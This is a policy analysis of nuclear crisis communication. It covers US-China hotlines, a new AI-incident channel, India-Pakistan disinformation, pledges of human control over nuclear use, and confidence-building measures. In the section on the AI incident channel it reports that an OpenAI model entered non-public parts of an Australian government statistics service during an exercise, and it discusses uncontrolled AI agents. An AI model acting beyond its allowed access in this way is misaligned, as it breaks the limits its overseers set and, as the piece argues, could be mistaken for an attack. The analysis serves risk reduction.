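China and the United States have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. To use the defence line, one side asks to schedule a call and the other decides whether to accept.

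China has often chosen not to talk to the United States during a crisis. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane landed on Hainan after colliding with a Chinese fighter, and for hours American officials could not get anyone senior in China to take their calls. In August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, the American defense secretary asked for a call right after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China refused, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. The two countries agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023.

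Some of this is bureaucratic, because a Chinese officer would be unwise to improvise with the Americans before the Communist Party has settled its position. Ghai may have waited for instructions in New Delhi for a similar reason. But policy also plays a part. Chinese officials have long suspected that safety arrangements make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate close to their coast. They would rather keep them away, which gives them a reason to leave the risk in place. They also treat contact as a favour and withdraw it when relations are bad, even though it is most needed then.

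The two sides also disagree about which officials should talk to each other. China's defense minister does not command its forces, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes that Washington has long avoided suggesting he is the right counterpart for an American defense secretary. In May 2026, Pete Hegseth accompanied Trump to China, becoming the first defense secretary to travel there with a president. He talked to the minister at a banquet but apparently held no separate meeting with him.

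Crisis communication between the United States and China may be improving. In its account of the May talks, China called for better use of communication channels, including military ones. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Past agreements failed because Beijing chose not to answer calls, and it could still do so under a memorandum.

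### The AI incident channel

A few days before the September summit, the United States proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. At the summit, the United States and China agreed on a new kind of line, a "bilateral communication channel", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government said it was for "AI incidents".

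Most details of the US-China AI notification channel are still undecided. A week after the announcement, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent was still saying he planned to propose a notification process (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

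The channel does not seem designed for a military crisis. Bessent told Axios that the talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls, and terrorists or criminals using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He did not mention targeting software or decision-support systems. But an uncontrolled agent could still cause a military crisis. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. If a model did the same to a Chinese military network while tension over Taiwan was high, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered it.

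Such a call would work only if the American official making it knew what had happened. The company running the model might find out first, or might not find out at all. Beijing would then have to believe the official's explanation, even though a real attacker would give the same one. The governments could make it more believable by sharing technical evidence, but that could reveal how their systems work. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

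### False reports in May 2025

Hotlines matter more when leaders can't trust other sources of information. During the India-Pakistan fighting, Indian television channels falsely reported that Islamabad had fallen and Karachi had been attacked. Social-media users passed off old videos and video-game footage as combat. In one widely shared deepfake, Pakistan's chief military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. People McClafferty interviewed in both countries said the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to tell which sources to trust.

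Television anchors can spread invented reports without AI, and putting a new caption on an old clip is easier than making a deepfake. Officials told some of the most consequential falsehoods, including Pakistan's denial that it had sent drones and its claim that Indian missiles had landed on Amritsar.

McClafferty calls false information a potential accelerant of inadvertent escalation. Fabricated victories may have raised public pressure for retaliation, but they may also have helped end the fighting, since people on each side already believed they had won.

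### Could a third party start a nuclear war?

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a smaller nuclear power might deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, and it never happened. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) argues that AI, cyber tools and drones make it more plausible, because a state or armed group could now attempt it cheaply and without nuclear weapons of its own.

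Johnson describes two ways an attacker could mislead a government. The first is to use AI-assisted hacking against early-warning satellites and radars, so that the government sees a false attack or misses a real one. Johnson thinks this is beyond most non-state groups today but expects AI to make it easier. The second is to feed false information directly to the people making decisions. People who are short of time and overloaded with data tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgement, which a well-timed fake would exploit.

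The second route is far easier to attempt than when Johnson wrote, because convincing fake audio and video now cost almost nothing to make. Getting a government to act on a fake is harder. Pakistan would check a forged video of an Indian general ordering a nuclear strike against its radars, spies and intercepts, none of which would show a strike being prepared. The video would be most dangerous if it fitted real events, as it would have on the night of 9 May 2025, or if leaders had only minutes to check it.

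### Have leaders been fooled, or only publics?

Johnson gives an example of a false report that fooled a leader. In 2016 a website called AWD News claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and the exchange ended there. There is no sign that Pakistan's armed forces acted on the report.

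A more serious case came in 2008, two days after gunmen began their attack on Mumbai, when a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert in response. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, tracked down the real Mukherjee, who said he had made no such call. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant using a mobile phone in a Pakistani prison. If Dawn was right, the call was an attempt at catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a war between two states.

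The evidence from May 2025 is thinner. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted in the Senate from a fake British newspaper page praising the Pakistani air force, but he did so days after the ceasefire. An Indian journalist also reported a short hotline conversation at 10:38 am on 10 May about Pakistani fears of an imminent attack on Karachi's port. The Indian navy was at sea and could have attacked Karachi, so those fears may not have come from Indian television, which had been reporting such an attack. India's official timeline doesn't include the conversation, and Clary is not sure it happened as described.

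Leaders have believed fakes, and at least once military forces moved because of one, but no known case has led to an attack. There may be cases that nobody has exposed, since a government that changed its alert level because of a forgery would have little reason to say so.

In 2008 an American secretary of state who could reach both sides exposed a hoax call to Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, from someone posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. Zardari's staff could also have checked the call themselves by phoning Mukherjee's office on a number they already had. Voice cloning makes such checks more important because an impostor no longer needs to be a good mimic. It may also lead leaders to distrust genuine calls. Impersonating someone is much harder on a dedicated, encrypted line with trained operators at both ends than on an ordinary telephone, but the line is useful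 only if someone answers it.

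## What have states promised about human control of nuclear weapons?

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised that people, rather than AI, will stay in control of nuclear use. None of these promises is a treaty. The broadest covers both the launch decision and the information that reaches a leader, while the best known covers only the decision.

### Who has promised what

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in July 2022, when they said they would keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They made it in a joint paper sent to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognizes five nuclear weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring the weapons.

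On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed nothing, but each government included the statement in its own account of the meeting. The statement is China's only explicit commitment on the subject.

Pakistan's commitment comes from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. Pakistan joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the 2024 summit's Blueprint for Action, which includes a point on human control and involvement in nuclear decisions (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*).

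In its defence authorization act for 2025, the US Congress also declared a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The provision states a policy but does not prohibit anything. A stronger bill, introduced in 2023, would have banned spending on systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

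The last column of the table shows how each state voted in committee on a 2025 United Nations resolution about AI in nuclear command.

| State | Position on human control | UN committee vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 joint paper, 2024 understanding with China, 2024 Blueprint, statement of policy in law | Against |
| Britain | 2022 joint paper, 2024 Blueprint | Against |
| France | 2022 joint paper, 2024 Blueprint | Against |
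| China | 2024 understanding with the United States | Not against |
| Pakistan | 2024 Blueprint | Not against |
| Russia | No formal pledge | Against |
| India | No formal pledge | Not against |
| Israel | No pledge; does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Against |
| North Korea | No pledge; its law requires an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its command system | Against |

A government that has made no pledge may still want people to decide. According to Su and colleagues, Western studies find broad agreement among Russian experts that people should control nuclear use, which seems to match Russian military thinking for the near term. In India the discussion is unofficial. Retired officers have called for human oversight, and one of them, Prakash Menon, argued in 2023 that India should publicly rule out autonomous launch.

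### Why did nuclear-armed states oppose the UN resolution?

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December, "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines saying that these systems will not start a launch decision on their own. Mexico proposed the resolution, which was the General Assembly's first on this subject. Despite the word "demands", the resolution does not bind states.

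The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear weapon state voted against it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. The earlier committee vote was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a record of the session by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists the eight opponents in that vote as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States.

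Britain and France therefore voted against a text that quotes their own promise. The American position is partly clearer because the United States explained its vote on a broader resolution about military AI that autumn. It had supported a similar text in 2024, but this time it voted against the resolution with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The committee approved it by 166 votes to 5. The American delegation warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

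That can't be the whole explanation for Britain and France, which were not among the five opponents of the broader text. They presumably objected to something in the nuclear one. A nuclear-armed state might dislike at least two of its features. It calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it asks governments to tell international forums how they put human control into practice, though only voluntarily and without harming national security. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

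States without nuclear weapons have kept pressing the issue. The Stockholm Initiative, a group that works for nuclear disarmament, raised the effect of emerging technologies in a working paper for the 2026 NPT review conference. Argentina belongs to the group but voted against Mexico's resolution about six months later. The conference does not seem to have settled much on AI. Kimball wrote in September 2026, after it ended, that there were still no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone accountable.

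Military AI summits have also lost support. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 REAIM summit in Spain signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

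### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The newest commitment is also the least clear. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

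Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China did say in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), but that phrase could apply to civilian AI as easily as to missiles. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

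If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding goes further than the Lima one because it also covers conventional operations. But the word "major" leaves a large gap. Sending a few drones against one early-warning radar would be a small military operation, but it could still badly frighten a nuclear-armed government. Bessent also spoke of "SI", or super intelligence. Targeting software that merges old maps with new satellite images is not superintelligent, so either government could say the agreement doesn't apply to it.

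The United States has resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. UN talks on these weapons ended on 21 November, the day after Bessent's interview, with an agreement that left open whether future rules would be legally binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

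### What the promises cover

AI can influence a crisis through warning, analysis and conventional targeting long before anyone considers a launch. The table shows which of these stages each text covers when read literally.

| Text | Launch decision | Warning and analysis | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 joint paper | Yes | Yes, if "critical to informing" the decision | No |
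| Biden-Xi understanding, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| US statement of policy | Yes, in carrying out the president's decision | Not explicitly | No |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes, within NC3 | No |
| Bessent's account, 2026 | Presumably | Unclear | Only if "major" |

The word "informing" makes the 2022 paper much stronger than the Lima sentence. A government that kept this commitment would need to involve people in assessing a missile warning as well as in deciding how to respond. But the paper doesn't specify which actions are critical or how much involvement is enough, so one officer glancing at a screen might satisfy it.

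The UN resolution covers all of NC3, but governments define it differently. Su and colleagues explain that the American definition includes situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces, while in China the term mainly refers to the software in technical command systems. The same promise could therefore cover the work of an American satellite analyst but not that of a Chinese one.

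The biggest omission from these promises is conventional attacks. An American commander could let software choose which Chinese missile launchers to bomb, including nuclear ones, without breaking the Lima understanding. Kimball warns of AI-planned attacks on nuclear infrastructure and writes that India carried out such an attack on Pakistan in 2025. The evidence for that example is weak. Su and colleagues cite a Pakistani think tank for the claim that India's BrahMos missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition. Even if they did, that wouldn't show that AI chose the targets, and no public evidence shows that AI planned the strike on Nur Khan.

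### What can a person add when machines supply the information?

Writers on automation distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system takes it, and a human "on the loop", who can stop a system that otherwise acts on its own. Either person could prevent a mistake, but whether they recognize it depends on how much time they have and what they know beyond the system's output.

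A government could truthfully say that a human checks every warning, whether those checks catch most false alarms or only a few. Suppose, using invented figures, that warning software falsely reports an attack once every 1,000 days. If officers can consult a separate radar, they might catch nine of ten false reports, so one would reach the leader about every 27 years. If they see only the software's own summary, they might catch one in ten, and a false report would reach the leader about every three years.

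The kind of software also matters. Messmer distinguishes rule-based systems, which give the same answer each time, from neural networks, which learn patterns from data and whose answers are hard to explain. An officer can trace a rule and notice that it doesn't fit the situation. With a neural network, the officer may have only a conclusion and a confidence score. To doubt them, the officer would need outside knowledge, such as Petrov's idea of how a real attack would begin.

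It is even harder for a person to catch a mistake when software leaves something out. An officer can question an alarm, but has no reason to ask about signs of an attack that the system has filtered out, or about a missing image showing that a building is now a school. Kimball similarly worries that commanders who choose from an algorithm's list of options may never see a diplomatic step it failed to include. Su and colleagues note that an enemy could also skew what the software reports by tampering with its training data.

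A promise of human control also achieves little if people don't have enough time to make a decision. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. According to Messmer, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies people as targets, similarly lacked the time to verify its recommendations.

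A human decision still has value under these conditions. A leader can refuse to act on any single report, however certain it looks, and can consider things that no sensor measures, such as a conversation with the other side's president that morning. Someone is also accountable for the decision afterwards. But refusing is hard under a launch-on-warning posture. China has promised human control over nuclear use, yet Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of its missile force, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before enemy warheads landed. Such a launch would be consistent with the promise, but the person ordering it would have almost no information except what the warning system provided.

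### Is a narrow promise worth having?

Messmer argues that states should start by promising human control of the launch decision. She suggests extending the Biden-Xi understanding to all nuclear-armed states, or asking each leader for a separate statement if a joint one is too difficult. Such a promise should be easy to make, since leaders have little wish to hand their most important decision to a machine. It could also give officials grounds to reject a proposal for automated launch. She hopes talks between nuclear-armed states would then build enough confidence for further agreements on how they use AI.

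Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient. He wants a formal and ideally binding commitment, backed by regular reports from the armed forces and independent audits. Without these, outsiders have no way to check a promise about software. A satellite can count missile silos but can't show whether a launch order needs a human signature, and a government could remove that requirement with a software update. Su and colleagues add that governments may go back on their positions as strategic priorities change, particularly if they decide that responding at machine speed would give them an advantage.

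Messmer and Kimball disagree more about how much to expect from the first step than about what would be desirable. The record since the Lima understanding supports Kimball's view. In the two years after it, the United States voted against a broader text at the UN, China did not vote for it, and neither government wrote down their next understanding on military AI. The period is short and includes a change of American president, so it doesn't prove that a narrow promise can never lead to a wider one, but it does suggest that a wider one won't follow automatically.

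Some states may also have reasons not to promise human control. North Korea threatens automatic retaliation in its law, probably to deter attacks on its leaders, and promising human control would weaken that threat. Perimeter, the Soviet system for automated retaliation, left the last step to an officer in a bunker. If Russia still has it, Russia could probably sign a narrow pledge without changing the system, and other governments would still not know how much information the officer would have before deciding.

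## Which confidence-building measures could reduce the risk?

Confidence-building measures try to stop leaders from mistaking a test, an exercise or an accident for an attack, without limiting either side's arsenal. They mostly cover things a rival can see, such as missile tests, warships and aircraft near a border, whereas outsiders cannot easily check a government's promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have several such agreements, as do the United States and Russia, but most predate cheap long-range drones.

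### What India and Pakistan have agreed

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. According to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), the agreement followed information that India would attack Pakistan's installations. The two countries have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls this the only agreement they have carried out without fail, and *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* finds that both complied during conflict as well as peace.

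India and Pakistan's non-attack agreement has been easy to keep because neither side had much to gain from bombing a power reactor. The text, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), covers reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and stores of nuclear or radioactive material, but does not mention air bases, radars or command posts. A literal reading might include warhead stores, since they contain nuclear material, but a government would then have to tell its rival where they were. Each side has questioned whether the other's list of facilities is complete, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. The ban also covers only actions "aimed at" causing damage, so if an Indian drone did come down on the Kirana Hills by mistake, it did not breach the agreement.

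In 1991 India and Pakistan signed one agreement on military exercises and another on airspace. The first requires 15 to 90 days' notice of major exercises and requires warships to stay at least three nautical miles apart. Under the *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations*, combat aircraft must stay at least 10 kilometres from the other country's airspace, and each air force must investigate accidental violations and report the results. The list of combat aircraft includes fighters, bombers, reconnaissance aircraft and armed helicopters, but not drones. A drone with a camera is arguably a reconnaissance aircraft, but a drone built to crash into its target doesn't fit any category on the list.

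These distance rules have not settled arguments about who broke them. When India shot down a Pakistani maritime aircraft in 1999, it accused Pakistan of violating the airspace agreement, while Pakistan said the aircraft had been in its own airspace (Reuters' *India says Pakistan violated airspace accord*). The two countries also blamed each other when an Indian and a Pakistani naval vessel collided in the northern Arabian Sea on 15 September 2026. India said the collision caused no major damage (The Straits Times' *India, Pakistan trade blame and protests over navy collision*, 2026).

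Pakistan said an Indian warship had repeatedly tried to enter an exercise area and then made a dangerous turn. India said the Pakistani ship had approached its warship at high speed. Each government accused the other of breaking the 1991 agreement on exercises. Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026) reports that India cited Article 10, which contains the three-mile rule. Two ships heading towards each other at 25 knots each would cover three nautical miles in less than four minutes, and each captain could say that the other closed the gap. In *India-Pakistan Navy Ship Collision Sparks Alarm over Unintended Escalation* (Hussain, 2026), a retired Pakistani admiral, Ahmad Saeed, points out that Article 10 has no rules for manoeuvring or procedure for investigating an incident. When that article was published, neither government had released video or tracking data.

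India and Pakistan's 2005 *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window and launch sites at least 40 kilometres from the border. It covers only surface-to-surface ballistic missiles and so excludes cruise missiles, although Pakistan had tested its first one less than two months before the signing. A Pakistani embassy official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact* said the limits reflected reservations on both sides and hoped for wider commitments later.

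In 2007 India and Pakistan agreed to tell each other immediately about any nuclear weapon accident that could spread fallout across the border or risk a nuclear war. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an extension to 2022 in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension* (2017), and the Stimson Center memo still counted the agreement among the existing measures in 2024. No accident has tested the agreement, and the BrahMos missile that India fired into Pakistan by mistake in 2022 apparently did not qualify. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, applies only to accidents "relating to nuclear weapons", and the missile was unarmed.

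### What Washington and Moscow still have

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972, after years of collisions and near misses. It requires ships to use agreed signals, to avoid simulating attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's vessels, and to keep well clear of each other, though it sets no fixed distance. Naval officers from both countries meet to review incidents. A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities added procedures for troops who stray across a border and for interference with command networks.

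New START limited the weapons themselves, capping the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so much of the verification had stopped before the treaty expired in February 2026. Kimball writes that the Trump administration then promised a "new era" of multilateral arms control but has not engaged constructively with Russia or China. The United States and Russia still have a 1988 agreement to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, which did not depend on New START.

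The table shows how little these agreements cover the weapons used in recent crises.

| Agreement | Cruise missiles | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| India-Pakistan, nuclear installations, 1988 | Bans their use against the sites it covers | Same |
| India-Pakistan, exercises, 1991 | Only as part of a major exercise | Same |
| India-Pakistan, airspace, 1991 | No | Not named |
| India-Pakistan, missile tests, 2005 | No | No |
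| India-Pakistan, nuclear accidents, 2007 | Only if a nuclear weapon is involved | Same |
| US-Soviet, incidents at sea, 1972 | No notice of tests | Not named |
| New START, expired 2026 | Only indirectly, through limits on heavy bombers | No |

### Notice of cruise missile and drone tests

The simplest proposal, which the Stimson Center memo supports, is to add cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement so that neither side mistakes a test for an attack. The two governments would not need a new treaty, since the existing one provides for annual consultations and amendments. But when the memo appeared in 2024, they had not held a nuclear dialogue for more than a decade.

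Governments would comply much as they do now, by sending notice through their foreign ministries and warning pilots and ships. Each side could use radar to check part of the other's compliance, but might miss a low-flying cruise missile far from the border. A government might cheat to hide a new weapon or announce a test to disguise an attack.

Announcing missile tests in advance could make them less alarming but make accidental launches more alarming. Suppose that one in every 1,000 missile launches near a border is an attack and the rest are tests or mistakes, that governments announce 95 percent of the innocent launches, and that attackers disguise an attack as an announced test 10 percent of the time. An announced launch would then have about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being an attack. An unannounced launch, including an accidental one, would appear to have a nearly 2 percent chance, up from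 0.1 percent without advance notices.

India was not testing a missile on the evening of the BrahMos accident in 2022, so it would have had nothing to announce under a rule requiring notice of cruise missile tests. The lack of notice would have given Pakistan more reason to suspect an attack. The memo nevertheless uses the accident as its main example, arguing that notice of tests would have left Pakistan better prepared. Extending the 2007 agreement to accidents with any missile would address such a case more directly.

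A notification rule for drones also needs a minimum size, because smugglers regularly fly small ones across the border without filing notices. A rule limited to drones that can carry a warhead several hundred kilometres would cover those most easily mistaken for missiles and exclude thousands of small ones.

### Keeping strikes away from radars and command posts

A no-strike commitment would address a more dangerous mistake. If an opponent bombs a nuclear warning radar or command post during a conventional war, the victim may think a nuclear attack is next. Su and colleagues suggest steps to keep drones and loitering munitions from targeting nuclear infrastructure. The 1988 agreement could be a model, with command posts and warning radars added to its lists.

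Large warning radars are the easiest sites to include in a pledge not to attack, since satellites can already see them and listing them reveals nothing new. Command posts are harder to include because some are secret. Damage from an attack would usually be visible, but it might be unclear who was responsible. A US-Russian pledge also wouldn't have bound Ukraine, which attacked the Armavir and Orsk radars in 2024.

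The owner of a protected site could cheat by putting air defences or conventional headquarters beside it. An attacker has less to gain from cheating during a conventional war, unless the site also helps the enemy fight. No pledge will stop an attacker that is about to start a nuclear war. The commitment is therefore useful only while both sides still want to keep the war conventional, which is when the misreading would occur.

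South Korea threatens North Korea's leaders with missile strikes, and the United States would want to destroy an enemy's means of launching nuclear weapons if a war turned nuclear, so neither is likely to promise never to attack such targets. They could more easily promise not to attack them first, or not to use conventional weapons against them. But South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so the second promise would mean giving up its whole plan.

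### Telling nuclear missiles from conventional ones

China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, which illustrates the case for keeping nuclear and conventional missiles apart. If each type had its own bases, launchers and crews, an opponent could attack the conventional ones without accidentally destroying nuclear weapons. Distinctive markings would cost less, but an opponent would have to see them in time and trust them.

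*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which a treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. They used detectors to measure the neutrons coming from the warheads, and the readings differed between the two types. A similar method might confirm that a missile on a conventional base carries no nuclear warhead. It would require letting foreign inspectors within a short distance of the missile, and China has never accepted such inspections of its nuclear forces.

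Separation also makes a disarming strike easier. In the earlier example, a brigade had 24 launchers, six of them nuclear. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher it aimed at, independently of the others, it would have about an 8 percent chance of destroying all 24, but a 53 percent chance of destroying all six nuclear launchers if it knew which they were. A state with a small arsenal therefore has a good reason to refuse separation.

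China also has reasons to cheat on separating its nuclear missiles from its conventional ones. It could hide nuclear warheads among conventional missiles to help them survive, or label conventional missiles as nuclear to deter attacks on them. The United States would gain most from an honest separation in a war over Taiwan, since it would be the one attacking the launchers, so China might want something in return. A larger Chinese arsenal on missiles in silos and submarines could make the DF-26's ambiguity less valuable, but Beijing has shown no sign that it is ready to give that ambiguity up.

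### Rules for meeting an autonomous system

Su and colleagues propose using the 1972 and 1989 agreements as models for handling incidents involving military AI. They doubt that states will ban whole categories of useful weapons, but think states might agree on rules for operating them. Such rules could reduce collisions and make it easier to show that a collision was an accident.

An incidents agreement for autonomous vessels would have to cover decisions that a captain now makes. The 1972 rules depend on someone on board being able to read a signal and respond. A ship without a crew could instead broadcast its owner's identity, stop or turn away when hailed, and record its movements. After a collision, both sides would exchange those records within a fixed time. Navies could check most of this with their own radars and cameras, without inspecting any software. A government would be most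 tempted to cheat if it wanted to harass a rival's ships and blame a software fault.

Rules of this kind work poorly under water. Drones that follow missile submarines are among the systems most likely to alarm a nuclear-armed state, but a navy that complained about one would reveal that its submarine was nearby. Other states would also be unable to see whether a sonar used AI. Australia, Britain and the United States planned to test such sonar in the Pacific.

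Such agreements have some support. China, France, Russia and the United States have joined a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, adopted in 2014. Su and colleagues think it could be a starting point. Pakistan presented India with a draft incidents-at-sea agreement in 2006, but Hussain quotes Saeed as saying that the two countries still have neither an agreement nor a communication line between their navies. China has long been suspicious of safety rules at sea and may resist anything stricter than the voluntary code.

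### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons that ended in November 2026 left open whether any future rules will be legally binding. The Singapore broadcaster CNA blamed opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

Even binding rules on fully autonomous weapons might have little effect on a nuclear crisis. They would probably not cover most of the drones used in May 2025 and Operation Spiderweb, or targeting software that gives an officer a list of targets. A drone that searched by itself for a radar to attack might be covered, depending on how governments define human involvement. Su and colleagues quote Russia as rejecting any discussion of the "forms and degrees" of that involvement, while the United States prefers to talk about human judgement rather than control.

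Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an early, achievable goal. They would extend it to all dual-capable platforms, because otherwise a state could call its autonomous drone conventional and fit it with a nuclear weapon later. Few states would lose a weapon they already have, which makes the ban easier to accept. Russia is the main exception, because of its Poseidon underwater drone. Inspectors could count Poseidons much more easily than they could check how much their software decides.

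### Limits and tests for command software

Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks", software limits in command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. One version would prevent targeting software from recommending a strike near a known nuclear site until a senior officer had separately approved it. Another could slow the system after a certain number of strikes to give leaders time to look at what the enemy was doing.

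No rival could verify such limits with confidence. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, while researchers have no equivalent way to show in advance what an AI system will do. A government could show inspectors one program and run another. It would be most tempted to remove the limits in wartime, when speed seemed most valuable.

But a firebreak can help the government that installs it even if the rival has none. An American commander who does not want to destroy Chinese nuclear warheads by accident would benefit from a warning that a target may contain them. Verification matters less when each side has its own reason to adopt a measure. Making a firebreak work is the harder problem, because the software needs an accurate list of nuclear sites and officers must take its warnings seriously. Before the strike on the school in Minab, officials reportedly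 ignored alerts to recheck old intelligence.

Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism, similar to one that technology companies discussed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Such a mechanism might suit a system for planning conventional strikes, but in a nuclear warning system, an enemy could try to trigger the shutdown so that the system's owner couldn't detect an attack.

Shared testing standards would address errors before anyone used the software in a crisis. Governments could agree to measure false alarms, test systems on situations unlike their training data, and repeat the tests after every major update, without having to share the results. Each side benefits if the other's weapons are harder to use by mistake. Su and colleagues compare such standards with past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

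Testers would need about 82 years (30,000 days) without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that warning software gives one on no more than one day in 10,000. They would have to use simulations instead, and a simulated crisis may leave out whatever would confuse the software in a real one. A government could also claim to meet a standard without doing the tests, though it would then be relying on a system it had little reason to trust. Kimball wants independent audits to prevent this. Armed forces are likely to resist them, because a good audit would record the system's weaknesses.

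### Slower nuclear forces

Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. Giving up launch on warning would leave more time to check an alarm, whether it came from AI, an older computer or a person.

A promise to wait leaves no visible trace, so a rival would have to take it on trust. Storing warheads away from missiles is easier to check and gives a stronger guarantee, but it would require inspections like those under New START, which the United States and Russia no longer have. Separate storage also creates a new danger in a crisis. If both sides started returning warheads to their missiles, the faster one would have an advantage for a few hours, so each might rush. Depots that still held warheads would also be tempting targets.

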